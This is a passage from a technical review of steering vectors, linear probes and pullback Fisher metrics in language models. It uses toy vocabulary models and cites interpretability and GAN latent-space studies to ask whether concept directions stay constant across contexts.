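The three transport rules agree wherever the metric doesn't change, because H(λ₁)⁻¹H(λ₀) is then the identity. The fourth view therefore treats linear structure as a local approximation. Within a region where the metric is nearly constant, one matrix M approximates it, so a probe β has about the same steering vector, M⁻¹β, at every hidden state, and the angle between two steering vectors is also about the same. The same probe may need a different steering vector in another region, and two concepts that are perpendicular in one region may not be perpendicular in another.

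One way to quantify "nearly constant" is to assume that the squared length of every step changes by at most a factor of k, up or down, between two hidden states. Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the penalty for steering with the wrong metric, and under this assumption the bound is (k + 1/k)²/4. A standard inequality also limits how far an angle that is 90 degrees at one state can differ from 90 degrees at the other.

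| Largest change in squared length | KL divergence relative to the best direction, at most | Change in a right angle, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 1.01 | 5° |
| Factor of 2 | 1.56 | 37° |
| Factor of 10 | 25.5 | 79° |

Small changes in the metric therefore do little harm. A 10% change adds at most about 1% to the loss, because the added loss grows with the square of the change.

### The size of a region at the final layer

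For any direction u, the squared length uᵀHu is the variance of u·γ under the model's prediction. Moving the hidden state from λ to λ + tv changes each token's probability at the rate P(y)·v·(γ_y − φ), where φ is the average unembedding vector. The variance therefore changes at the rate

d/dt (uᵀHu) = E[(u·(γ − φ))² · v·(γ − φ)],

which is a third central moment. Let R be the spread of v·γ over the vocabulary, its largest value minus its smallest. The last factor, v·(γ − φ), can't be larger than R in absolute value, so the variance grows or shrinks at a rate of at most R times itself. After a step of length t,

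e^(−Rt) ≤ uᵀH(λ + tv)u / uᵀH(λ)u ≤ e^(Rt).

In the four-word model, v·γ is either −1 or 1 along each axis, so R = 2. A step of 0.05 changes the metric by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 10%. The squared length along the first axis falls by 9.5% at λ₁ = 3, close to the bound, but by only 0.25% at λ₁ = 0.

The product Rt is also the largest change that the step makes to the log-odds between any two tokens, so no squared length can change by a larger factor than the odds of the most affected pair. Raising a concept from 10% to 90% multiplies its odds by 81, and the bound allows the metric to change by the same factor, so steering this strongly may not stay within a single region. Two unrelated prompts can easily differ by more than that.

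The bound is a worst case, however, so it guarantees small regions without ruling out large ones. In the four-word model, going from 10% female to 90% female raises the squared length along the first axis from 0.36 to 1 and then lowers it back to 0.36, so the metric is the same at both ends. In a real vocabulary, R depends on the most extreme tokens, which may have almost no probability in the contexts that matter.

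If linear structure is local at the final layer, its regions group contexts by predicted next word rather than by subject, because the metric H depends on the context only through the prediction. Two medical reports can have very different metrics if one is about to continue with "the" and the other with "patient". A medical report and a poem can have nearly the same metric if both are about to continue with "of".

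Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, apply the local approach to language and vision models. They start from one input and create two sets of variants, one that keeps the meaning and one that changes it. They average the Fisher matrix over each set and look for directions v that maximize

vᵀF_changed v / vᵀ(F_kept + εI)v,

where ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator positive. These are directions to which the prediction is much more sensitive around the meaning-changing variants than around the paraphrases. Each input gets its own directions. Within a neighbourhood, though, Tanvir and Zhong add the matrices in the layer's ordinary coordinates and argue that they need no parallel transport, since they are comparing responses to one shared intervention. Their method is thus the second view applied one neighbourhood at a time. Since an arithmetic mean doesn't require near-constancy,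 the method's success would not show that the metric is nearly constant within a neighbourhood.

### An obstacle before the final normalization

Most language models rescale the last layer's output to a standard size before they compute the logits. So far λ has meant the hidden state after this normalization. Let h be the hidden state just before it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the result depends only on the direction of h, so for any positive number c

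f(ch) = f(h).

Differentiating both sides with respect to h gives cJ(ch) = J(h). The prediction is the same at h and ch, so H is the same too, and the pullback metric obeys

G(ch) = J(ch)ᵀ H J(ch) = G(h)/c².

Doubling the length of the hidden state therefore divides the squared length of any given step by four. A metric that scales this way can't be constant along a ray from the origin unless it is zero there.

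For a steering vector v of any size, f(ch + v) = f(h + v/c) exactly, so adding v to a hidden state ten times as long has the same effect as adding a tenth of v to the original. We can see this in the four-word model by putting a normalization in front of it that gives every λ a length of √2. At h = (0, 1), the female share is 50% and French words are more likely. Adding (1, 0) turns h into (1, 1) and raises the female share to 88%. At h = (0, 10), the initial prediction is the same, but adding (1, 0) raises the female share only to 57%.

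The normalization also lowers the French share in the first case from 94% to 88%, although the vector has no French component, because making one coordinate larger leaves less of the fixed length for the other. Log-odds are exactly linear in the hidden state after the normalization but not in the state just before it, and this linearity is the best argument for the first view.

This obstacle rules out a constant metric, but the best steering direction can still be constant. When the hidden state h is scaled up by a factor of c, the pulled-back probe q = Jᵀβ shrinks by a factor of c and the inverse of G grows by a factor of c². The best steering step therefore becomes c times longer and keeps its direction. One direction works along the whole ray if the steering vector is scaled with the length of the hidden state.

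The exact law applies only just before the final normalization. After an earlier layer, each later layer takes a normalized copy of the hidden state as input but adds its output to the original. Wang and colleagues point out that this residual path preserves the directions that normalization alone would erase. Making h longer at an earlier layer also makes the later layers' additions smaller relative to h, which can change the prediction. Because those layers normalize their input, a fixed vector probably still tends to have less effect on a longer hidden state, but no formula as simple as G(h)/c² holds.

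### Constancy is sufficient but not necessary

The ray suggests a weaker requirement than constancy. By Wang and colleagues' cost formula, a fixed vector v is the best small step for the probe β exactly when v is parallel to H(λ)⁻¹β. For v to be the best in every context, we need

H(λ)v = c(λ)β,

where c(λ) can be any positive number that varies with the context. The metric may change as much as it likes in other respects.

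The four-word model meets this condition. Its metric is H(λ) = diag(sech²λ₁, sech²λ₂), which maps (1, 0) to sech²λ₁ times (1, 0). The squared length of (1, 0) falls from 1 at λ₁ = 0 to about 0.01 at λ₁ = 3, yet (1, 0) is still the best direction at every λ. This is a counterexample to the claim that linear structure needs a nearly constant metric.

But this condition puts a strong constraint on the vocabulary. We can write any hidden state as λ = sv + w with β·w = 0. Under the condition, changing s never alters the slope of A in any direction w, so A splits into a function of s plus a function of w. Since A is the logarithm of a sum over tokens, the sum is a product of one factor that depends on s and another that depends on w. That can happen for every λ only if the vocabulary forms a complete grid, in which each value of the concept occurs with each combination of the other coordinates,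 in the same proportions throughout. "King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" form such a grid, but a real vocabulary doesn't, because the comma, for example, has no feminine counterpart.

With the ten neutral words added, the vocabulary no longer forms a grid of gender by language. In this fourteen-word model, H(λ) maps (1, 0) to (H₁₁, H₁₂), and the second entry is zero only where the model gives equal probability to the two genders or to the two languages. The table shows values as λ moves along the diagonal, where the probability of "reine" steadily increases.

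| Position λ | Probability of the neutral words | Best direction for the probe (1, 0) | Relative cost of adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 71% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 51% | (1, −0.41) | 1.21 |
| (2, 2) | 15% | (1, −0.66) | 1.79 |
| (3, 3) | 2.4% | (1, −0.71) | 2.00 |

Surprisingly, the neutral words have the most influence on how much steps towards female and towards French overlap where those words are least likely. At (3, 3), "reine" has 97% of the probability and the neutral words have most of the rest. Small steps in the two directions therefore overlap even more than at (1, 1), although both have very small effects.

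The grid argument also counts against the strictest form of the fourth view. The function A is analytic, so its values in any small region determine it everywhere. The proportionality condition therefore can't hold exactly in one region and fail in another. At the final layer, a fixed vector is exactly the best for its probe either everywhere or in no region, though it can be approximately the best in some regions and not in others.

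For the approximate case, Wang and colleagues give a useful formula for the penalty. Compare the metric someone used with the true one, along axes on which the two differ only by stretching, and let b be the stretching factor on each axis. The relative cost is then

1 + Var(b)/(E[b])²,

where each axis has a weight according to how much of the concept lies along it. A metric that is wrong by the same factor in every direction has no variance and costs nothing. A metric that is badly wrong only on axes the concept doesn't use also costs nothing, which is why the four-word model tolerates a hundredfold change. Position dependence is a problem for a fixed direction only to the extent that it stretches the concept's own axes unequally.

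In practice, a fixed vector can also avoid the penalty, since it does little off-target damage when the total probability of the concept's word pairs stays steady. Park, Nief and colleagues give an example in which the model puts nearly all its probability on such pairs and the vector favours every paired word over every neutral one. This does not show whether the metric is constant, and it requires contexts in which almost every likely next word belongs to one of the concept's pairs.

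### A direction can outlast its approximation

The formula ½ δhᵀGδh uses the metric at the starting point, so it becomes unreliable once a step is long enough for the metric to change. Wang and colleagues calculate how long that is. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions they use, and let C be a constant such that the error in the formula is at most C‖δh‖³. The quadratic term is at least ½m‖δh‖², so the error is at most a fraction η of it whenever

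‖δh‖ ≤ ηm/(2C).

This is the validity radius, capped at the distance up to which C is valid. One might expect steering directions to fail beyond this radius too. The test used synthetic softmax models small enough to compute the metric, the radius and the step with the least KL divergence exactly. It covered three model sizes, with 300 cases each, and changed the probe's reading by 0.1.

| Model | Median step, in validity radii | Median cosine with the exact optimum | Median KL divergence of Euclidean steering, relative to Fisher steering |
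|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1,183 | 0.997 | 2.39 |
| Small | 82 | 1.000 | 1.58 |
| Medium | 288 | 1.000 | 1.80 |

The direction remained almost perfect at steps 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius.

Part of the explanation is that the radius is extremely conservative. It assumes that a single step could combine the flattest direction of the metric with the largest possible error. When the eigenvalues span several orders of magnitude, as they do in trained models, m and the radius are both tiny. The bound on metric change gives a better estimate at the final layer, where the quadratic formula is accurate to within about 10% for any step that changes no log-odds by more than 0.28, however flat the metric is in other directions. A change of 0.1 in the probe's reading is also modest, raising the concept's odds by about 11% if the probe measures log-odds. The study therefore shows that the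 radius badly underestimates how far the direction holds, but it doesn't show that the direction still holds when the concept's probability changes from 10% to 90%.

Another reason is that if the metric shrinks by the same factor in all the relevant directions, the best direction stays the same even though every predicted divergence is wrong. In the four-word model, the quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 4.5 nats for a step from λ₁ = 0 to λ₁ = 3, and the true value is 2.3, but (1, 0) is the best direction for steps of every length.

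Small errors in direction also matter little, because the best step minimizes the quadratic formula, whose value changes slowly near the minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that, for any other step with the same effect on the probe, the formula's value exceeds the minimum by half the squared Fisher length of the difference between the two steps. An error of 1% of the optimal step's Fisher length therefore raises the value by 0.01%. Even large errors add almost nothing if they lie along the metric's flat directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity with the optimal direction is the wrong test, since a step can have a poor cosine and still be nearly optimal.

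The fourteen-word model shows both effects over a longer distance. At (1, 1), the best small step for the female probe is along (1, −0.41). Following this direction in a straight line until λ₁ = 2 multiplies the odds of female against male by 7.4. Dual steering, which finds the true minimum of the KL divergence, ends at about (2, 0.65), so its overall direction is (1, −0.35), about 3 degrees away. On the way, the squared length of a step along the first axis falls by 26% and that of a step along the second rises by 46%. The straight line still produces only 0.9% more KL divergence than the minimum, while adding (1, 0) produces 22% more. In this case, a direction computed once at the start was good enough well outside the region where the metric is nearly constant.

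Wang and colleagues rely on something similar in large models. They steer in 30 small steps, and for the two models with 8 billion parameters they compute the Jacobian only at the starting point, updating H and the probe as they go. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as much compute and gave less accurate results, because the noise in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of updating it. This suggests that the Jacobian changes slowly along a steering path within one context, though the fixed Jacobian was compared only with noisy estimates. It is also little evidence about how the Jacobian differs between contexts, which can be much further apart than the two ends of a steering path.

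### Precedents in image generators

Researchers had a version of this debate about image generators several years earlier. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. They had found directions in the space of latent vectors that seemed to change one attribute, such as age or head angle, in any picture, and they wanted to know how reliable these directions were.

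Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured the metric at 100 to 1,000 random positions in the latent space of each of several image generators. They defined the distance between two latent vectors as the perceptual difference between their images, estimated by a network that approximates human judgements of similarity, which gives a metric of the form JᵀJ. The metric was highly anisotropic everywhere, with eigenvalues that spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude.

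The metric was also similar from place to place. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors of the metric at one position, measured their squared lengths under the metric at another, and correlated these with the second metric's eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation was 0.934 for BigGAN and between 0.92 and 0.99 for simpler generators. For StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, it was 0.64–0.73 in the random input space Z and 0.87–0.89 in the learned latent space W.

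They concluded that a single averaged metric makes sense for each generator. Rotating the latent space to align with that metric's eigenvectors helped an optimizer find the latent vector for a given photograph. They also asked 185 people to look at five images changed along the same direction and rate how similar the changes were, from 1 to 9. The average rating was 6.72 for the leading eigenvectors and 6.12 for the last ones, a real but small difference.

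These correlations are good evidence of a shared pattern, but not of constancy. A correlation of logarithms doesn't change if the whole metric is multiplied by a constant. It can also stay high despite large errors when the eigenvalues cover such a wide range. If they were spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, a correlation of 0.934 would still allow typical errors of a factor of four or five in individual directions. Wang and Ponce's result is closer to the proportionality condition, in which the scale can vary while the important directions stay roughly the same.

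In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) describe the W space of StyleGAN2 as globally warped. At each point they computed the directions in which W varies most when the random input changes slightly. These local directions spanned similar subspaces at neighbouring points but quite different ones at two random points, though the difference was smaller than between random subspaces. Global directions from two earlier methods worked for short steps, but image quality collapsed at longer ones. It held up much better along the local directions. The most stable method followed a curve, recomputing the local directions after each short step and continuing along the one most similar to the last, which is a rough form of transport.

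The two results are compatible because they concern different halves of the network. Wang and Ponce measured how a step in W changes the image, while Choi and colleagues measured which parts of W the generator uses. Small steps in a given direction could have the same effect everywhere, yet a long step in that direction could still leave the region the generator uses. The same distinction applies to language models, where the pullback metric describes what the later layers do with a hidden state, but not whether ordinary text would produce that state.

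Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing the fourth view directly in these models, in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*. They gave each layer of StyleGAN2's mapping network, which turns Z into W, a distortion score, defined as the average distance between the local subspaces at two random points divided by the average distance at two nearby points. They then compared image quality after moving along a local direction with quality after moving along a global one. As the fourth view predicts, the global direction's disadvantage was larger in more distorted layers, with correlations of 0.98, 0.81 and 0.70 in three versions of the model. However, the mapping network has only eight layers, so each correlation rests on at most eight points, and the test used only the first direction of each kind. It also measured image quality, which can stay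 high even when a direction changes the wrong attribute.

A global direction can still be useful when local directions vary. In *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) averaged the local directions into one global set. Because ordinary averaging doesn't work for subspaces, they used the Fréchet mean, which is the subspace with the smallest total squared distance to the local ones. They then averaged rotations to find the best set of directions within it. The result separated attributes better and damaged images less than earlier global methods. Applying only the second stage to the subspaces from those earlier methods also improved the separation, so some of the failures of global directions came from a poor choice of directions rather than from the warping of the space.

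## How much the metric changes from context to context

Wang and Ponce measured each image generator's metric at many positions and compared the results. Researchers have mostly measured the metric of language models at one position at a time. Those measurements show anisotropy, meaning that a model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Only differences in the metric between positions would threaten global directions, and there is much less evidence about such differences.

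The second view would be exactly right if a model's metric were diag(0.07, 1) at every hidden state. We could then multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by √0.07 and divide the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by the same number, which would leave the predictions unchanged and make the metric the identity everywhere. This change is linear, so a vector that steered in every context before would still do so after the same rescaling.

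In the four-word model, however, the metric is diag(0.07, 1) at λ = (2, 0) and diag(1, 0.07) at λ = (0, 2). The rescaling that makes the metric Euclidean at (2, 0) turns the metric at (0, 2) into diag(14, 0.07), which is even more lopsided. No single linear change of coordinates makes both metrics Euclidean. But both have eigenvalues 0.07 and 1, so a study that reports only eigenvalues can't distinguish this model from one with a constant metric.

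### The shape of the metric at one position

To measure anisotropy, Wang and colleagues computed the pullback metric G of GPT-2 Small exactly, at 100 contexts for each of four layers, and compared it with the closest multiple of the identity matrix. The error was more than 97% of the size of G at every layer.

That figure is less dramatic than it seems. In d dimensions the error equals √(1 − r/d), where r is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. A metric that was equally sensitive to 33 of GPT-2's 768 directions and ignored the rest would have an error of 97.8%. The test also fully counts anisotropy that is the same at every position. A metric of diag(0.07, 1) everywhere would have an error of 66%, although a single rescaling of the coordinates would remove the anisotropy.

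Their other measure is the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. A metric that is equally sensitive to k directions and insensitive to the rest has an effective rank of k.

| Model and layer | Dimensions | Median effective rank | Middle half of contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 768 | 18 | 14–25 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 768 | 29 | 21–42 |
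| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 768 | 117 | 39–152 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 768 | 131 | 52–154 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 8 | 4,096 | 4.3 | 2.6–7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 4,096 | 5.6 | 2.9–11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 24 | 4,096 | 4.5 | 2.6–12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 4,096 | 3.2 | 2.1–5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 4,096 | 4.5 | 2.3–6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 4,096 | 6.1 | 2.9–9.7 |

The figures for the larger models are not comparable with those for GPT-2 Small. For Llama and Qwen, Wang and colleagues kept only the 50 leading directions and roughly the thousand most likely tokens, so the effective rank could not exceed 50, whereas the exact figure for GPT-2 Small at layer 11 is 131. Dropping small eigenvalues always lowers the effective rank, so the true values for the larger models are higher than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

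Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, also measured anisotropy, but computed H at intermediate layers without the Jacobian that turns it into G. In standard transformers with 516 dimensions, H had an effective rank of only 8.

Kerce then varied two features of the architecture, stream separation and per-layer supervision, in a 2×2 design, holding vocabulary and parameter count equal. Kerce's *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (2026) describes stream separation as keeping a token's own representation apart from what the model adds from context. Per-layer supervision is an extra training loss that makes every layer predict the next token. (In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), this loss has a base weight of 0.1 and counts more at later layers.) Stream separation improved the effective rank by "up to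 22", which could mean 22 more directions or 22 times as many. Per-layer supervision helped less. A nearly degenerate metric is therefore partly a result of the architecture.

Kerce also found that the cosine between a concept's primal and dual directions predicts how well steering works at a layer, with a threshold near 0.3. The matrix H converts one direction into the other, so the cosine is 1 when H scales all the relevant directions equally and falls as H rotates one away from the other. A constant metric can also produce a low cosine, so the threshold doesn't test whether linear steering can survive a varying metric. If a constant metric is 42 times as sensitive to one direction as to another, some vectors have a cosine as low as 0.3 with their converted versions. The threshold may well be a useful warning that adding a probe's weights will go wrong, but it doesn't show whether the correct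 steering vector differs between contexts.

### What the spread in rank shows

The last column of the table is more useful here than the medians because it shows how much effective rank varies between contexts. Multiplying a metric by a constant doesn't change its effective rank, so if G were the same in every context up to scale, all 100 contexts would have the same effective rank. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the contexts have effective ranks from 39 to 152. The computation was exact, so this spread can't be estimation noise, and GPT-2's metric must change with position by more than a scale factor.

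This is only indirect evidence about orientation, meaning which directions are the sensitive ones, because effective rank and orientation can each change without the other. In the four-word model, moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.3, but the best step for changing gender is still (1, 0). In the fourteen-word model, the effective rank is 1.8 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the prediction is most sensitive to the direction (1, 1) at one position and to (1, −1), 90 degrees away, at the other.

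The metric's rank probably depends mostly on how certain the model is. Picozzi compared two ways of predicting how many directions of the final-layer metric matter in a given context, using 14 models and 192 contexts. One used only the sorted list of token probabilities, and the other also used the tokens' unembedding vectors. The probabilities alone predicted it better in all seven model families. A context with two plausible next words has few sensitive directions and one with a hundred has many, whichever words they are.

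The metric's orientation depends on which words those are. Zhang shows that, in whitened coordinates, the metric's principal directions align with those of the token embeddings' covariance, weighted by the current prediction. Suppose one context leaves a choice between "Paris" and "Lyon" and another a choice between "ran" and "walked". The metric has rank 1 in both contexts, but it is sensitive only to the difference between the two cities in the first and only to the difference between the two verbs in the second.

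The metric's orientation at the final layer must therefore change somewhat, by an amount that depends on how many likely words two contexts share. If all the likely words were equally likely and had perpendicular vectors, the overlap between the two sensitive subspaces (the average squared cosine between them) would roughly equal the fraction of likely words in common. The actual overlap could be large, because commas and words like "the" are likely in many contexts and related words have similar vectors. By comparison, two random 18-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would overlap by only about 2%.

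Anisotropy does affect how much a change in the metric's orientation can matter. A metric that is equally sensitive to every direction has no orientation to change. If a few dozen directions carry nearly all the sensitivity, a step that has almost no effect in one context could have one of the largest effects in another.

### Shared across models

Picozzi describes the output geometry of language models as "shared", meaning shared across models rather than across contexts. Picozzi gave ten models the same 200 passages of natural text and, for each model, computed the Fisher distance between its predictions for every pair of passages. The ranking of pairs by distance was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. When Picozzi compared hidden states by cosine instead, the correlation was 0.62 at the middle layer and 0.61 at the last.

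This finding is about distances between contexts. Those distances could match perfectly across ten models even if the metric pointed in a different direction for every passage.

Picozzi also compared the metric's eigenvectors, again between models, not between contexts. Each eigenvector moves probability towards some words and away from others, so eigenvectors can be compared even when the models have different hidden states. The raw overlap between models was high, but about 89% of the overlap among the leading eigenvectors also appeared in a control that kept how much each word's probability moved and randomized the rest. The overlap exceeded the control by 0.080 for the leading eigenvectors and by 0.013 for those ranked 90 to 120.

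Comparisons between contexts need a similar control, because two contexts that both make "the" likely will have overlapping metrics for that reason alone. This overlap does help a fixed steering vector work in both contexts, but it is weak evidence that the model treats a concept such as gender the same way in both.

The 99 measurements that support the formula for G don't show how much the metric changes from context to context either. Each one used the metric at a hidden state to predict the effect of a small step from that same state, so the formula would be just as accurate if the metric were completely different at every hidden state.

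In Picozzi's experiment with reusable steering vectors, taking the metric from the four donor prompts instead of the four reference prompts at least doubled the side effects. This is the best evidence in Picozzi's work that the metric changes in a way that matters. If the metric had been the same in all eight prompts up to scale, the two vectors and their side effects would have been nearly identical.

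This experiment tests position dependence, and the penalty is not small. But the average covers only four prompts, and each prompt's metric is sensitive to only a few directions, so the average can easily miss a direction that matters elsewhere. The experiment shows that a metric from a handful of contexts transfers imperfectly to another handful. The penalty might be much smaller with an average over a thousand prompts.

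Picozzi also proves a bound on how much H can change between two predictions p and q. For a step of length 1, the squared Fisher length changes by at most

6R²‖√p − √q‖,

where R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the unembedding vectors and the square roots apply to each token's probability. Picozzi introduces the bound to compare models, but it holds equally for two contexts in one model. Unfortunately it is too loose to help. The squared length of such a step is never more than R², so the bound is informative only when ‖√p − √q‖ is below 1/6. Changing a choice between two words from 50:50 to 66:34 already reaches that limit, whereas two contexts with no likely words in common have a distance close to √2, or 1.41.

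Tanvir and Zhong come close to having the necessary data. All their directions are in the same coordinates, so they could compare those found around two unrelated inputs. They say that the orientation and axis lengths of the metric "may vary" from place to place, but they tested other things, such as whether the directions are reproducible and whether changing a hidden state along them changes meaning. They report that directions based on the Fisher metric were generally more reproducible than directions based on how hidden states vary. This is encouraging, because comparing the directions at two inputs would be pointless if neither set were reproducible, but it doesn't show how much the two sets overlap.

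### Stable regions

At earlier layers, the metric can also change because the Jacobian J does. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives some evidence that J varies. A transformer layer computes a vector w from the hidden state h and adds it to h. The paper compares two matrices that summarize this computation, the best linear prediction of w from h and the average Jacobian of w. The two would be identical if the layer were linear, but their cosine was only 0.44 on real hidden states, so the Jacobian of w must change from one state to another.

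The cosine was 0.98 on synthetic states drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. By Stein's lemma, the two matrices agree for normally distributed inputs however nonlinear the layer is, so the 0.98 does not show that the layer is nearly linear there. The 0.44 also overstates the effect on the metric, because the layer's full Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of w, and the identity part is the same everywhere.

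Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured the change in sensitivity more directly. They took the last token's hidden state after the first layer from each of two prompts, giving A and B. They reran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and recorded how far the last layer's output moved. If the layers in between were linear, this distance would grow in proportion to α.

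For similar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" in place of "mist", it nearly did. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very", the output barely moved at first, then changed sharply, then barely moved again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

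They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, with OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The jump was gentler but still present when they intervened after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B.

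This measures how the metric depends on position. The slope at the start of the curve is the length of the step B − A under the metric JᵀJ there, and the slope at any later point is at most the step's length at that point. So if the curve starts flat and then rises steeply, the same step has become longer. Janiak and colleagues measured the output before the unembedding and softmax, so the change comes from the Jacobian and not from H.

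The implications for real contexts are less clear. The hidden states halfway between A and B are mixtures that the model may never produce, and both real states lie in flat parts of the curve. The experiment shows that the metric at a real hidden state differs from the metric halfway to another one, but the metric could still be much the same at A and at B. The curves also follow one direction at a time, so they show changes in length but not in orientation. When the prompts are unrelated, the model is processing a mixture of two texts even at α = 1, because only the last token's hidden state changes and the rest of the first prompt stays in place.

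In a "stable region", the output stays nearly constant, so the metric is small along the tested direction. A small metric can still vary by a large factor, so this stability does not establish the nearly constant metric that the fourth view requires. The nearly straight lines for similar prompts support the fourth view better, because a constant metric would produce a steady slope. In larger Qwen2 models, however, results for similar and dissimilar pairs differed less. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, the regions where one metric is good enough may shrink as models improve.

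Hidden states can form a curved set even if the metric is the same everywhere, and this curvature is also easy to confuse with a changing metric. A circle drawn on flat paper, for example, has a tangent that rotates all the way round, although the paper's metric is constant. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) estimated how curved the set of hidden states is at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including how fast its tangent directions rotate between neighbouring points. These properties helped predict how quickly sparse autoencoders, which approximate hidden states with a large dictionary of directions, improve as the dictionary grows. They used ordinary Euclidean distances throughout, and noted that the pullback metric depends on position through both the Jacobian and the prediction, but didn't compute it. Their results may be a problem for small dictionaries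 of directions, but they are not evidence that the metric changes.

### How to measure the change directly

One direct measurement would compare the most sensitive directions at two contexts. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are the k leading orthonormal eigenvectors of G at each context, the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The angles are all zero if the subspaces are the same and all 90 degrees if they are orthogonal. For random subspaces of a d-dimensional hidden space, the expected average squared cosine is k/d.

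These angles depend on the choice of coordinates. To remove the constant part of the anisotropy before measuring them, let Ḡ be the average of G over many contexts and replace each G with Ḡ^(−1/2) G Ḡ^(−1/2), adding a little damping if Ḡ is nearly singular. A constant metric then becomes the identity everywhere, so Wang and colleagues' test of distance from the identity would measure only position dependence. The error would drop from 66% to zero if the metric were diag(0.07, 1) everywhere, but it would stay at 66% with the four-word model's metrics at (2, 0) and (0, 2).

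Even this could exaggerate the problem for a particular concept. In the fourteen-word model, the most sensitive directions at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90 degrees apart, yet adding the fixed vector (1, 0) produces only 21% more KL divergence than the best small step at either position. A better test for a given steering vector v is to compute H(λ)v at many final hidden states and measure how much its direction varies. By the proportionality condition, v is the best small step for the same probe in every context only if that direction never changes. For v = (1, 0) in the fourteen-word model, the direction differs by 45 degrees between the two positions.

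At an earlier layer, the probe also changes with context, so Gv has to be compared with the pulled-back probe q = Jᵀβ in each context. The cosine between them would again depend on the coordinates, but the ratio (vᵀGv)(qᵀG⁻¹q)/(q·v)² does not, and it directly measures the penalty for using v. Picozzi uses a damped version of this ratio to predict the penalty for Euclidean steering.

Picozzi computes Gv without building G, using one forward and one backward pass of automatic differentiation, so testing one steering vector on a thousand contexts is feasible even for a model with billions of parameters. Computing the cost ratio also requires G⁻¹q, which takes more work. No published study appears to have reported the angles or the variation of H(λ)v across contexts for a language model. However, the 100 exact metrics per layer that Wang and colleagues computed for GPT-2 Small would be enough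 for a first estimate of the angles.

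## Whether concept directions stay the same across contexts

We can test whether a concept's direction from one context works in another without knowing how much the metric changes. If it seems to fail, there are three possible reasons. The hidden states may have moved along an unchanged direction, as when a model starts to treat a false statement as true. The direction may have changed. Or later layers may respond differently to the same direction, so the same steering vector has a different effect on the output.

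| What happened | Readings of the old probe | Probe refitted in the new context | Effect of the old steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| States moved along the direction | Change for the statements affected | Same direction | Same |
| The direction turned | Separate the concept less well | New direction | Usually weaker |
| Later layers respond differently | Same | Same direction | Different |

The probe has to be refitted on examples that the model still treats the same way. Suppose a model starts to treat "yes" as the true answer to questions whose real answer is "no". A probe refitted to the real answers to those questions would point the opposite way, even though the truth direction hadn't changed and only the hidden states had moved.

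### A conversation that reverses the answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the chat model Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and showed the model each question with both possible answers. They then fitted a probe to predict from the hidden state at the answer token whether the answer was factual. They fitted an ethics probe in the same way, using ethical questions. Their main measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the non-factual answers higher overall.

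Both probes' margins became negative when the prompt declared that today was opposite day and gave two examples of reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions also fell from 99% to 11.8%, so the first factuality probe may have been tracking which answer the prompt called for. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on normal and opposite-day prompts together.

They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The new probe still separated factual from non-factual answers to generic questions, but the margin became negative on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

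Lampinen and colleagues fitted their probe once and kept it fixed, so only its readings changed over the conversation. Late in the conversation, the probe still classified factual answers to generic questions as factual. The study therefore shows hidden states moving along a direction that stays roughly the same, although *Representations in Motion* (2026) summarizes it as finding that linear directions change dramatically.

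A positive generic margin doesn't rule out a partial turn in the difference between factual and non-factual states. If that difference had started out parallel to the probe's weights and turned by 60 degrees, the margin would have halved but stayed positive. Refitting the probe to generic questions late in the conversation would show whether this happened.

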